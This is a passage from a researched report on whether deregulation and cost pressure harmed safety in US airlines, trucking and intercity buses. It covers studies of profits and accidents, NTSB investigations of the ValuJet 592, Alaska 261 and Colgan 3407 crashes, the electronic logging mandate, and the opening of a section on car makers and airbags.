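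Rose suggests several reasons why the largest airlines might protect safety in a bad year. They can borrow more easily or draw on larger reserves, so they do not have to choose between repairs and wages. They also fly so often that their accident records reflect their actual risk, which gives them more of a reputation to lose. The FAA may also inspect them more closely. In terms of the six questions, a large airline can better afford safety, its customers can better judge its risk, and it is more likely to be caught if it cuts corners.

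A 1986 survey by the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, suggests that size did not protect every airline. About half of the pilots who responded said their aircraft had become less airworthy since deregulation. Ten per cent said their airline frequently pressed them to break the rules by flying with equipment out of order, and another 40 per cent said it sometimes did. The union had its own reasons to criticise deregulation, but those reasons do not easily explain Moses and Savage's finding that pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely to report declining maintenance and poor training.

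Savage gives two possible reasons why no wave of crashes followed. One is luck. The other is that an airline in trouble can rely for a while on the skilled staff, new aircraft and spare parts it paid for in better years. If so, accident rates understate the damage to safety at first, and an airline may go bankrupt before its cuts cause a crash.

### Later tests

Economists have not always found a link between profits and safety. Golbe (1986) found none among 11 large airlines in the 1960s, although her sample was small. In 1988, GAO reviewed the research and counted as many studies that found no link as studies that found one. Evans later studied about 100 airlines using data from 1970 to 1987 and got nearly the same estimate as Rose, but with less precision.

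More recent studies cover more countries. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) examined 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) covered the same number of airlines, countries and years, so it is not an independent check. It found that airlines had less cash and other short-term assets relative to their short-term debts in years when they had accidents, and scored worse on a standard predictor of bankruptcy. Their average profit margins were almost the same as in years without accidents. These are raw averages, which don't account for big airlines having more accidents because they fly more. *Flying safe* also found fewer accidents in countries with stronger law enforcement.

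Madsen (2013) questions whether accidents fall steadily as profits rise. He found the most accidents at American airlines that were close to their profit targets, so if he is right, the riskiest airline may look financially healthy. A manager just short of a target can reach it by cutting the safety budget, but such cuts are too small to make up for a very bad year and unnecessary in a very good one.

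Fuel prices rise for every airline at once, so they can be used to study cost pressure separately from the quality of management. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, compared monthly fuel prices with 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at US airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10 per cent rise in fuel prices was associated with 8 to 9 per cent more accidents and incidents three months later. Higher fuel prices and interest rates were also associated with more violations of workplace safety rules, which Stamolampros takes as a sign that managers were cutting corners. The fuel result for accidents and incidents is fragile, because it is significant at a delay of three months but not at the other delays he tried.

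Unlike most of these studies, Stamolampros also tested the effect of competition directly, using a monthly measure of how far a few airlines dominated domestic traffic. Accidents were somewhat less frequent when the market was more concentrated, which is consistent with competition harming safety, but the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. This is weak evidence for a direct effect. There is better evidence that financial pressure affects safety, particularly at smaller airlines.

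### What a crash costs an airline

GAO looked for a measure the public could use to compare the safety of individual airlines and found none reliable enough. Even accident rates did not differ significantly between similar airlines. Reputation can therefore deter airlines from cutting safety only if customers, investors and insurers react strongly to the few accidents that happen.

Airlines' share prices fall only slightly after crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. When passengers were aboard, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 per cent on the first trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars, and by 1.5 per cent over two days. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) compared 34 crashes caused by pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. Shares fell by 2.3 per cent over two days after the pilot-error crashes and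 by about half as much after the others, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the two groups may not differ.

Airlines carry almost complete insurance for the aircraft and for claims by victims, so most of the fall in the share price must come from what investors expect to happen later, including higher premiums. After an at-fault crash, the extra cost of liability insurance over five years came to about 90 per cent of one year's premium before the crash. Mitchell and Maloney estimate that total insurance costs rose by about $10 million on average, a third to a half of the shareholders' loss.

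Lost bookings could account for the rest. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of traffic after crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that the airline lost 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Passengers may have become more willing to switch airlines once they had more choice. But the estimate is barely statistically significant, and it implies an average revenue loss of over $100 million, far more than the fall in the value of the airline's shares. Rivals also gained hardly any traffic, although they should have gained some if passengers were switching. People also returned quickly to a type of aircraft that had crashed. For two weeks after a DC-10 crash in 1989, a third of those who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it, but most of the effect had gone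 after eight weeks.

Rose warns that a mild reaction to a crash does not prove that reputation fails. Even a careful airline will sometimes have a crash, so passengers may learn little about its standards from one accident. Customers might still punish an airline severely if they caught it cheating, and this threat might keep airlines honest. But the penalty for a crash would also be small if passengers never found out about poor maintenance. The crash studies fit both explanations, so they give little reason to rely on reputation in place of inspections.

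### Commuter airlines and the rules of 1978

After deregulation, large airlines no longer had to keep unprofitable routes to small towns, and commuter airlines with small propeller aircraft took over many of them. In the late 1970s the commuter airlines were at least six times as dangerous as the large jet airlines, so the switch might have killed many people.

In 1978, when Congress deregulated fares, the FAA tightened the safety rules for commuter airlines. They had to employ better-qualified pilots, train their crews more and meet stricter maintenance requirements. The FAA also listed, for the first time, the minimum equipment each flight must carry. The commuter fleet nearly doubled between 1978 and 1994, but new competitors could not legally skip these measures to win passengers.

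Passenger deaths per million boardings on commuter airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, as one would expect from the new rules on maintenance, training and instruments. The large airlines, which did not go through the same change in rules, are a rough comparison group. In GAO's figures, their accident rate stayed about level from 1978 to 1986, while the commuter rate fell steadily.

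Savage gives most of the credit to better aircraft. The share of the commuter fleet with turboprops or jets, which are safer than piston-engine aircraft, rose from about a quarter in 1978 to about three-quarters in 1994. Growing traffic paid for much of this change, so competition may have helped safety here. His fleet figures do not show how far the change had gone by 1985, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Between 1970 and 1980, a group of commuter airlines working with Allegheny, a large jet airline, matched the jets' safety record. Differences in aircraft and routes probably do not fully explain this, which suggests that training and maintenance also mattered.

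Risk still varied widely among commuter airlines. In 1979–85 the 20 largest had 0.67 deaths per million boardings, the next 30 had 1.21 and the rest had 4.08, compared with 0.38 for the large jet airlines. The commuter airlines that replaced jets on a route were usually the largest ones, and they made fewer stops than the jets had. After adjusting for stops, Oster and Zorn estimated 0.87 deaths per million trips on a large commuter airline and 0.60 on a jet. Driving the same routes would have led to about two deaths per million trips.

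Savage estimated that new airlines, financially stressed airlines and the switch to commuter aircraft together caused 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air each year. He and Bylow (1991) also estimated that cheaper and more frequent flights prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year because people flew instead of driving. Both estimates rest on rough assumptions, but the second is so much larger that deregulation probably saved lives overall, mainly by making a safe form of travel cheaper rather than by making airlines more careful.

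## Three crashes at airlines under cost pressure

A crash investigation can sometimes show how a shortage of money led to a crash, which the statistics on profits and accidents cannot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes in the United States. It can recommend new rules but cannot impose them. It states a probable cause for each crash and usually lists contributing factors. Critics blamed cost-cutting for all three crashes below. The NTSB did not include money in the probable cause of any of them, though some of the failures it identified began with decisions about cost.

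### ValuJet 592: oxygen generators in the hold

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two DC-9s and had 22 aircraft by the end of 1994 and 52 by May 1996. The executive who took over operations in 1994 told investigators that he found maintenance records in poor shape and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". In early 1995 he and the company's president agreed to slow the airline's growth, but only to 18 to 21 new aircraft a year.

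ValuJet contracted out its heavy maintenance. It used 21 outside firms, three of which could do the most extensive work. One of the three was SabreTech in Miami, which relied on temporary labour. Of the 587 people who worked on three MD-80s that ValuJet had just bought, three-quarters came from labour contractors, and only about a third of these contract workers held a mechanic's licence. SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late. In late April 1996, with the work behind schedule, SabreTech ordered all its maintenance staff to work seven days a week until it had delivered the three aircraft.

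One of the jobs was to replace old oxygen generators, the steel cylinders above the seats that supply passengers' emergency masks. They make oxygen by a chemical reaction that can heat the cylinder to about 260°C. ValuJet's instructions told mechanics to put a safety cap over the firing pin of any unused generator. SabreTech had no caps in stock, and its contract apparently left ValuJet to supply such unusual parts. One mechanic said a supervisor told him there were none, but the supervisor denied that anyone had raised the matter. The mechanics removed about 144 generators, about 138 of them still live, and signed off the job without fitting caps. An inspector who knew about the problem also signed, after a lead mechanic assured him that the parts department would deal with it.

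The generators ended up on the floor of SabreTech's shipping area. A manager who was expecting a potential customer told staff to clear the floor, and a clerk repacked the generators in five boxes and labelled them "aircraft parts". A colleague wrote on the shipping ticket that the generators were empty. On 11 May, ValuJet loaded the boxes onto flight 592 to Atlanta, although the airline had no authority to carry hazardous materials. At least one generator went off and started a fire. Less than four minutes after the first unusual sound on the cockpit recording, the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard.

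The NTSB gave three probable causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare and label the generators properly, ValuJet had failed to oversee its contractor, and the FAA had failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

Cost pressure only partly explains SabreTech's failure. A mechanic described 12-hour shifts and great pressure to finish on time, but the NTSB did not conclude that the late fee or tiredness caused anyone to leave off the caps. The safe method was also cheap. Mechanics could have fired the old generators before discarding them, which needed no unusual equipment, and Alaska Airlines' instructions for the same job included this step.

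Outsourcing probably mattered more, because neither company made sure the caps arrived. ValuJet had three representatives at SabreTech, two of them from consultancies, and part of their job was to keep the work on schedule. One noticed a box of uncapped generators and asked staff to move it, but he did not follow up on the missing caps.

### Why the hold had no smoke detector

The FAA made the clearest decision to save money when it refused to require fire detectors and extinguishing systems in class D cargo holds. The generators were in one of these holds, which had neither and relied on a sealed lining to starve a fire of oxygen. This does not work if the cargo produces its own oxygen. In 1988, after chemicals caught fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet, the NTSB asked the FAA to require both systems. The FAA refused in August 1993. It estimated that they would cost airlines more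 than $350 million, too much to pass the government's cost-benefit test, and argued that they would give little protection against an illegal shipment of powerful oxidisers. After the crash, the NTSB concluded that flight 592 would probably have survived if the hold had had these systems.

The minimum safety standard was too low because the regulator thought raising it would cost too much. Competition between airlines does not explain the regulator's refusal well, since the rule would have applied to every US airline and none would have lost passengers to a rival by obeying it.

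The FAA also had plenty of warning about ValuJet. Its staff carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of the airline, but the inspector responsible for ValuJet's maintenance never completed one at SabreTech. The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors but did not get them, because he had enough under a staffing formula that ignored the airline's growth. In a report on 14 February 1996, a division at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its licence. The Atlanta office heard some of the concerns but did not see the report until after the crash. Two weeks after the report, and ten weeks before the crash, the Atlanta inspectors wrote to ValuJet that it seemed unable to manage its rapid growth, and stopped it from expanding.

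Regulators banned oxygen generators from the holds of passenger aircraft within two weeks. In June the FAA grounded ValuJet, which resumed flying in September with a much smaller fleet and later merged with AirTran and took its name. The FAA also told airlines to audit the firms that did their heavy maintenance. It required its own inspectors to visit those firms, but only once. The NTSB objected that contractors should get the same continuing scrutiny as an airline's own workshops. In 1998 the FAA adopted the cargo-hold rule it had rejected five years earlier and gave airlines until 2001 to fit the equipment.

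### Alaska Airlines 261: one part and two intervals

Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A jackscrew, a threaded rod that turns inside a nut, sets the angle of the horizontal surface on the aircraft's tail. The nut's threads wear quickly without grease. On flight 261 they had worn until they failed, and the pilots could no longer control whether the nose pointed up or down.

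To save money, Alaska serviced the jackscrew less often. An aircraft that visits the hangar less often costs less to maintain and can fly more. According to Situation Room, a website with no named author that summarises accident reports, Alaska greased the jackscrew every 700 flight hours in 1985 and every eight months, or about 2,550 hours, by 1996. It also extended the interval between checks for wear to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours. The FAA accepted both changes.

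The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003) and the accompanying press release attribute the crash to insufficient lubrication. The NTSB listed the longer intervals between greasings and between wear checks, and the FAA's approval of both, as contributing factors. Each longer interval made the other more dangerous, because a missed or botched greasing left the threads dry for longer and mechanics had fewer chances to notice the wear. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that investigators found the grease passage blocked with dry residue. Mechanics had last checked the wear in September 1997. They first measured it at the permitted limit and planned to replace the part, then measured again, got a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service. Under the 30-month interval, the next check was due about two months after the crash.

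This can be true even though Kennet found that airlines sent jet engines to the workshop less often after deregulation without having more engine shutdowns. An airliner can usually land safely after losing one engine, so airlines can learn from shutdowns which maintenance visits they can skip. The MD-80 series had no backup if the nut's threads failed completely, and the NTSB listed this as another contributing factor. We can therefore infer little from Kennet's result about parts whose first failure can destroy the aircraft.

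Alaska had defended its greasing interval by citing "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Past reliability is weak evidence when a part wears slowly, because a jackscrew that has not failed after years of greasing every 1,000 hours may still fail if the airline starts greasing it every 2,500. The rules did not set a common standard. Airlines agreed intervals with their own FAA inspectors, and many greased the part more often than Alaska did.

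Alaska suggested that the wrong type of grease had corroded the part, but investigators rejected this, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB rejects Alaska theory on crash of Flight 261* (2002). In its *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*, Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer, blamed poor lubrication and the airline's long inspection interval. Alaska told investigators that some maintenance procedures had been confusing and inconsistent, and that it now used better methods and checked wear at different intervals. The FAA ordered every operator to grease the jackscrew at least every 650 flight hours, slightly more often than Alaska had done in 1985.

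### Colgan 3407: a regional airline under a larger name

On 12 February 2009 a turboprop crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The passengers had bought tickets for Continental Connection, but a regional airline, Colgan Air, operated the flight and employed the pilots. Large US airlines hire regional partners to serve smaller cities at lower cost, and the partners compete for these contracts largely on price. Few passengers know which company employs the crew, and fewer could judge the crew's training.

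During the approach, the pilots failed to notice that they were flying too slowly. The control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift, or stall. The captain should have pushed the column forward to gain speed, but he pulled it back, and the aircraft stalled and fell.

The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) identifies the captain's reaction as the probable cause and lists four contributing factors: the crew did not monitor their speed, they broke the rule against unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight, the captain managed the flight badly, and Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing and managing speed in icy conditions. According to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*, there was not enough ice to seriously affect control.

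Victims' families and pilots' unions wanted a wider explanation. *Flight 3407 Crash Info*, by the flight instructor Trescott, describes how the public hearings had revealed tired pilots, a captain who had not disclosed several failed flight tests, and regional airlines that paid new pilots little more than the minimum wage. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to reach her base at Newark. On this view, low pay prevented pilots from living near their base, and long commutes left them tired, so they missed the falling speed.

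The inquiry supports only part of that argument. The Board thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but could not tell how much it had contributed, so it left fatigue out of the official causes. Its chair, Deborah Hersman, wanted to include it. FlightGlobal reported that Colgan blamed the crew and cited a simulator test as evidence that its training would have been good enough if they had followed it.

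Training bears more directly on the captain's mistake than pay does. The NTSB found that both pilots were qualified under federal rules and that the aircraft was properly maintained. An airline could therefore meet the legal minimum and still assign a flight to a captain who reacted wrongly to a stall warning. Competition for contracts could plausibly have discouraged Colgan from training its pilots beyond that minimum, but the official findings do not establish this.

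### The 2010 Act and the dispute over flying hours

The families campaigned for reform, and Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act in 2010. The act required the FAA to tighten pilot training, rewrite the rules on fatigue and create a database of pilots' records, so that airlines could find failed tests that applicants had not mentioned. It also required ticket websites to show which airline would operate each flight. This helps passengers avoid an airline they distrust, but it does not show how well the airline trains its crews.

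The most disputed change is the 1,500-hour rule, which took effect in 2013. It raised the flying experience required of first officers from about 250 hours to 1,500, with lower thresholds for military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses.

Regional airlines argue that the rule addresses the wrong problem. Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash* gives the first officer's total as 2,244 hours, and the captain had more than 3,000, so both would have met the requirement on the day of the crash. The airlines add that flying solo in a small aircraft teaches little about handling an airliner in a crew of two, and that the rule has caused pilot shortages and the loss of flights to small towns. Supporters reply that the rule would have prevented Colgan from hiring the captain when it did, with little more than 600 hours. Both sides have financial interests, since a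 smaller supply of pilots raises the wages that regional airlines pay and unions negotiate.

Supporters also point out that US passenger airlines had no comparable crash for nearly 16 years after Colgan. This is good evidence that flying became safer, but weak evidence for the hours rule, which took effect more than four years into that period. Better stall training, new fatigue rules and closer monitoring of flight data also arrived during those years. The case for the records database is easier to make. In 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas after its first officer reacted wrongly to an accidental change of flight mode. He had about 5,000 hours, but had not told the airline about some of his past training failures, and the FAA had still not finished the database.

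The new fatigue rules took effect in 2014. They give passenger pilots at least ten hours' rest before duty, including the chance to sleep for eight, and limit their working hours according to the time of day. Congress had not asked the FAA to exempt cargo airlines, but the agency did so because it calculated that the cost of covering them would exceed the benefit. It had rejected smoke detectors in 1993 for the same reason. Cargo pilots often fly at night and get just as tired as passenger pilots. A cargo crash would usually kill fewer people aboard, which reduces the calculated benefit, but the danger to people on the ground is much the same.

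### The collision near Washington

Between the Colgan crash and January 2025, scheduled US passenger airlines, excluding small commuter aircraft, had only two fatal accidents, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and each killed one passenger. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342 near Reagan National Airport in Washington. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that 67 people died, the most in a US aviation accident since November 2001.

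PSA, a regional airline, was flying the jet for American, much as Colgan had flown for Continental. But the NTSB did not blame cost-cutting by either airline. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reported that the NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport and had not acted on warnings from local controllers. The NTSB also criticised the Army's safety management and found that heavy traffic had overloaded the controllers.

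Better equipment might have prevented the collision. The jet's collision warning system worked as designed, but it could not give pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft at such a low altitude. A newer system that receives position signals directly from nearby aircraft could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before the collision. Federal rules did not require the newer system, so an airline that installed it would have taken on an expense that its rivals could legally avoid.

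## Trucking and intercity buses in the United States

Most people killed in truck crashes are not in the truck. According to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), crashes involving trucks with trailers killed about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles each year from 2016 to 2021. An airline crash kills the airline's own customers, but a company that ships goods with a careless trucking firm risks mainly its cargo, and it cannot see how long the driver has slept. Careless trucking firms therefore have less reason to fear losing customers than careless airlines do.

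### What Congress freed in 1980 and 1982

From 1935 a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), limited entry into trucking and let firms set rates jointly. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made entry much easier. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation* explains that the Act also let firms raise or lower rates by 10 per cent a year without approval, and told the ICC to stop forcing trucks to take roundabout routes. Mabley and Strack's *Deregulation* points out that the ICC could still restrict entry and regulate prices. But the commissioners at the time favoured deregulation and went further than the Act required. Federal safety rules stayed in force.

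*Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988), a summary of a conference of researchers, officials, firms and unions at Northwestern University, reported that the number of trucking firms more than doubled after deregulation. At the 20 largest, operating profit fell from 6.0 to 3.6 per cent of revenue between 1980 and 1985. Drivers' real wages, which had risen by half a per cent a year in the 1970s, fell by 3 per cent a year over the same five years, or about 14 per cent in total.

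Most long-distance firms pay drivers by the mile and little or nothing for time spent waiting to load. A driver whose mileage rate falls by 14 per cent must cover 16 per cent more miles to earn the same. At the same speed, that means driving 58 hours instead of 50. Many drivers falsified the paper logs of their hours, so it is hard to establish how much longer they worked each week.

The Bus Regulatory Reform Act of 1982 did much the same for intercity buses. It eased entry, gave companies more freedom over fares, and let them appeal to the ICC if a state refused to let them drop an unprofitable route.

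### Why falling crash rates do not settle the matter

Truck crashes became less frequent after the reform. Moses and Savage report that accidents per truck mile fell by about 30 per cent between 1978 and 1985. That figure is adjusted for inflation, which had pushed more minor accidents over the $2,000 reporting threshold. Firms reported these accidents themselves and had reason to leave some out. Fatal accidents, which are harder to hide, fell by about 15 per cent, from 0.064 per million truck miles in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85.

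Some of that decline had nothing to do with how carefully firms behaved. More people wore seat belts, so more survived crashes, and vehicles improved. Once the ICC stopped dictating their routes, trucks also moved onto interstate highways, which have fewer accidents per mile than other roads. Later years are also harder to compare, because in 1986 Congress increased funding for a programme that paid for almost ten times as many roadside inspections.

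Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, tried to separate these effects. Their model allows deregulation to affect safety in three ways: lower rates leave less money for safety, free choice of routes changes which roads trucks use, and firms change how many miles they drive. They fitted the model to accident data and found that deregulation had not made the highways more dangerous and may have made them safer. This doesn't show that firms kept up their safety standards, because moving to safer roads could have prevented as many crashes as cuts in safety spending caused.

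The papers at Northwestern give some reason to suspect that carriers skimped on safety after deregulation. Researchers linked deregulation to poorer maintenance and to weaker compliance with the rules on drivers' qualifications and hours, but these explained only a small part of all accidents. In a survey, drivers said that economic pressure had led them to adopt less safe practices. Moses and Savage distrust these answers because the drivers had to remember six years back and had just taken a pay cut. A 1970 survey had also found similar complaints before deregulation.

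In 1985, firms founded that year had 0.246 accidents per million miles, against 0.167 for firms founded in 1980–81. Moses and Savage interpret the difference as evidence that firms learn from experience. It may also reflect survival, because the worst of the older firms had probably closed by 1985. Moses and Savage could not link the new firms' higher accident rates to the kinds of safety violation that might have caused them.

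### Profits, size and crashes

The evidence on financial distress is thinner than for airlines, though it points the same way. Chow's paper at the conference found that trucking firms close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety. Bruning (1987) found that a 10 per cent improvement in a firm's return on investment was associated with a 3 per cent lower accident rate, but Moses and Savage warn that his study had statistical weaknesses.

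Newer data show that trucking firms' safety records differ considerably, even though the firms all face strong competition. An appendix to the National Academies report followed 1,365 large trucking firms from 2009 to 2022. Most of the variation in crashes and violations came from lasting differences between firms, so those with good records tended to keep them. Little is known about how the safest firms achieve their results, but size is part of the explanation. A firm twice as large had 14 per cent fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck, perhaps because, like the large airlines in Rose's study, inspectors check it more often and it has more of a reputation to protect.

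The same data give reason not to treat violations as a measure of danger. Some firms use only owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks and lease their services to the firm. These firms had 32 per cent more violations of the hours rules and 27 per cent more maintenance violations than firms with only employed drivers, but about 5 per cent fewer injury crashes. Their drivers may have more experience, which the data do not record.

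### Does higher pay make drivers safer?

On 25 February 1997, J. B. Hunt, a large long-distance trucking firm, raised its drivers' wages by an average of 39.1 per cent. Higher pay could reduce crashes by attracting and keeping better drivers. It could also give the same drivers less reason to speed or work too long, and more to lose if the firm dismisses them. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, tried to separate these two effects by following individual drivers.

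Drivers who worked at both the lower and the higher pay rate had fewer crashes after the raise, even after adjustment for their growing experience. Better recruitment cannot explain this improvement, because these were the same people. Drivers also became less likely to leave, but this reduced crashes only because the firm kept more of its older, experienced drivers. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

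The evidence lacks a comparison group, an objection the National Academies make to the main pay studies in general. No researcher has randomly assigned truck drivers to different kinds of pay. Comparing hourly drivers with drivers paid by the mile does not help much either, because hourly drivers usually have regular routes and sleep at home.

Belzer, an economist at Wayne State University, has continued this work with several colleagues. *Truck Driver Relative Pay and Motor Carrier Safety Performance* reports fewer crashes among firms in counties where truck drivers earn relatively well. The Regulatory Review's *Can Increased Trucker Salaries Lead to Safer Roadways?* (2024) describes an article in which Ju and Belzer argue that better-paid drivers have less reason to exceed the legal hours. Their argument assumes that drivers stop working once they have earned enough. The only clean experiment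 on this assumption studied bicycle couriers, whose pay per delivery rose by 25 per cent for four weeks. Only some of them reduced their effort after reaching a daily target.

Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads, but economic forces matter* summarises a study of more than 40,000 firms by Ryley, Conner and Belzer. The study found that the link between pay and safety weakens when jobs are scarce or firms face rising costs. A driver with no other offers may find it harder to refuse an unreasonable schedule, whatever the pay. The research on pay and safety is fairly consistent, but Belzer contributed to most of it, and the case would be much stronger if independent researchers confirmed it with real payroll data.

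J. B. Hunt raised wages though no law required it to. Price competition evidently did not stop at least one large firm from paying more when it saw an advantage.

### The electronic logging mandate

Truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. They had recorded their hours on paper since 1938. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, first petitioned for automatic recorders more than 29 years before its article *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016). From 18 December 2017 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus safety, required nearly all long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The government expected the requirement to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

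Firms appear to have broken the limits to take advantage of high freight prices, as well as because they were short of money. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices?* reports that before the mandate, firms drove more when prices were high and less when they fell. The devices restricted their ability to do this, which suggests that some of the extra driving had been illegal.

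Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied the federal mandate for truck monitoring devices using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large firms already had the devices, so the study used eight of them as a comparison group for the smaller firms that had waited. Among firms with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43 per cent, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

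After the electronic logging device mandate, crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among independent owner-operators and by 9 per cent among firms with two to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. The researchers attribute the rise to drivers going faster because they were still paid by the mile but could no longer drive longer hours. Government crash research makes this plausible. In a sample of 967 truck crashes, investigators noted that the truck was going too fast for the conditions in 23 per cent of cases and that its driver was tired in 13 per cent. A rule that reduces tiredness but increases speeding could easily make the roads more dangerous.

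The evidence that hours violations fell is stronger than the evidence that crashes rose. *Property Rights Restrictions and Self-Employed Workers* compared the affected drivers with exempt owner-operators, who resemble them much more closely than eight very large firms do, and also found fewer major hours violations. The crash result covers less than a year under the mandate, and 2018 was a very busy year for freight. If small firms drove more miles than usual, they would have had more crashes without driving less safely. In a separate difference-in-differences study of road deaths before and after the mandate, Elking (2022) found a possible increase and no sign of the promised reduction.

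The rise in speeding is also in dispute. The CCJ trade magazine article *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes a critic who accepts the crash findings but says speeding violations fell in his own data. He credits the tracking systems that firms often buy with the logging devices, which show managers how fast a truck is going. This may well be true of fleets whose managers monitor speed, but a driver who owns his only truck has no manager watching. The Arkansas researchers, however, found more unsafe driving in firms of every size.

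Drivers can also get round the hours rule. The electronic logging device records driving automatically, but drivers enter other work themselves, so they can log three hours at a loading dock as rest and save their legal working time for paid miles. One response is to monitor other practices too, such as speeding. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* reports that the research arm of the owner-operators' association welcomed the findings but worried that safety campaigners would use them to demand speed limiters. Karen Levy of Cornell University, interviewed in FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*, would rather deal with the causes of fatigue. As long as drivers are paid by the mile, they will have a reason to look for practices the regulator does not measure.

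### Curbside buses

Bus passengers, unlike most victims of truck crashes, choose the company that carries them. In the late 1990s small companies began selling very cheap trips between the Chinatowns of New York and Boston, picking up passengers at the curb instead of paying for a terminal. Larger companies later copied them. In March 2011 a bus returning to New York from a casino crashed in the Bronx, killing 15 people. Members of Congress then asked the National Transportation Safety Board to examine curbside bus companies.

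The NTSB reported that October that curbside companies had 1.4 fatal accidents per 100 vehicles between January 2005 and March 2011, compared with 0.2 for conventional scheduled companies. Newspapers repeated the claim that curbside buses were seven times as dangerous. In 2013 Jim Epstein of the magazine *Reason* obtained the list of accidents and argued that the NTSB had put many crashes of conventional buses, most of them Greyhound's, in the curbside group. If he is right, the sevenfold figure cannot be used to compare the two business models. Even with the right classification, a rate per vehicle would be a poor measure of safety, because a bus that runs between cities all day covers far more miles than one that sits in a depot.

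This evidence doesn't show that the small companies were safe, or settle whether low fares led them to skimp on safety. The National Academies' *Report Offers Strategies for Understanding the Impacts of Compensation and Working Conditions* does describe intercity bus drivers as a group as having consistently strong safety records.

### Companies that come back under a new name

A bad safety record can drive away a trucking or bus company's customers, raise its insurance premiums and eventually lead the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to shut it down. The owner of a small company can avoid this by closing it and registering another, often with the same vehicles and drivers. Regulators call these businesses chameleon carriers. In August 2008 a bus crashed near Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. Its owner had applied to register a new company after the FMCSA ordered his previous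 one to stop operating.

The FMCSA then began to check applications from bus companies and household movers against the records of firms it had shut down. In 2012 GAO found that bus companies and movers made up only about 2 per cent of new applicants, so nearly all freight companies were not checked. It also found that 18 per cent of the applicants that looked like chameleons later had a severe crash, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants. Some of the new firms with poor records may therefore have been old firms under new names, which would make inexperience look more dangerous than it is.

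In 2025 the FMCSA began requiring new applicants to prove their identity. This should stop owners from registering under invented names, but they can still register their next company in a relative's name.

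## Car makers from resisting airbags to advertising safety

A car maker with a famous brand cannot escape a bad record by closing and reopening under another name, as a small trucking firm can. Its customers are also among the people hurt when its cars protect them badly. Even so, American car makers spent most of the 1970s and early 1980s fighting rules that would have put airbags in ordinary cars. By 1990, Chrysler was using airbags to sell its cars.

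### Ford's 1956 campaign

In the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University found that being thrown from a car in a crash more than doubled the risk of significant injury. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes how Ford used this research in its 1956 models. The cars came standard with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and buyers could add lap belts and a padded dashboard for $25. Ford spent a third of its advertising budget promoting safety, which no car maker had done before.

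Chevrolet, Ford's main rival and a division of General Motors (GM), advertised power and styling and outsold Ford. In January 1956 Ford's management ordered its staff to play down safety, and by late summer its advertisements no longer mentioned it. Much of the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

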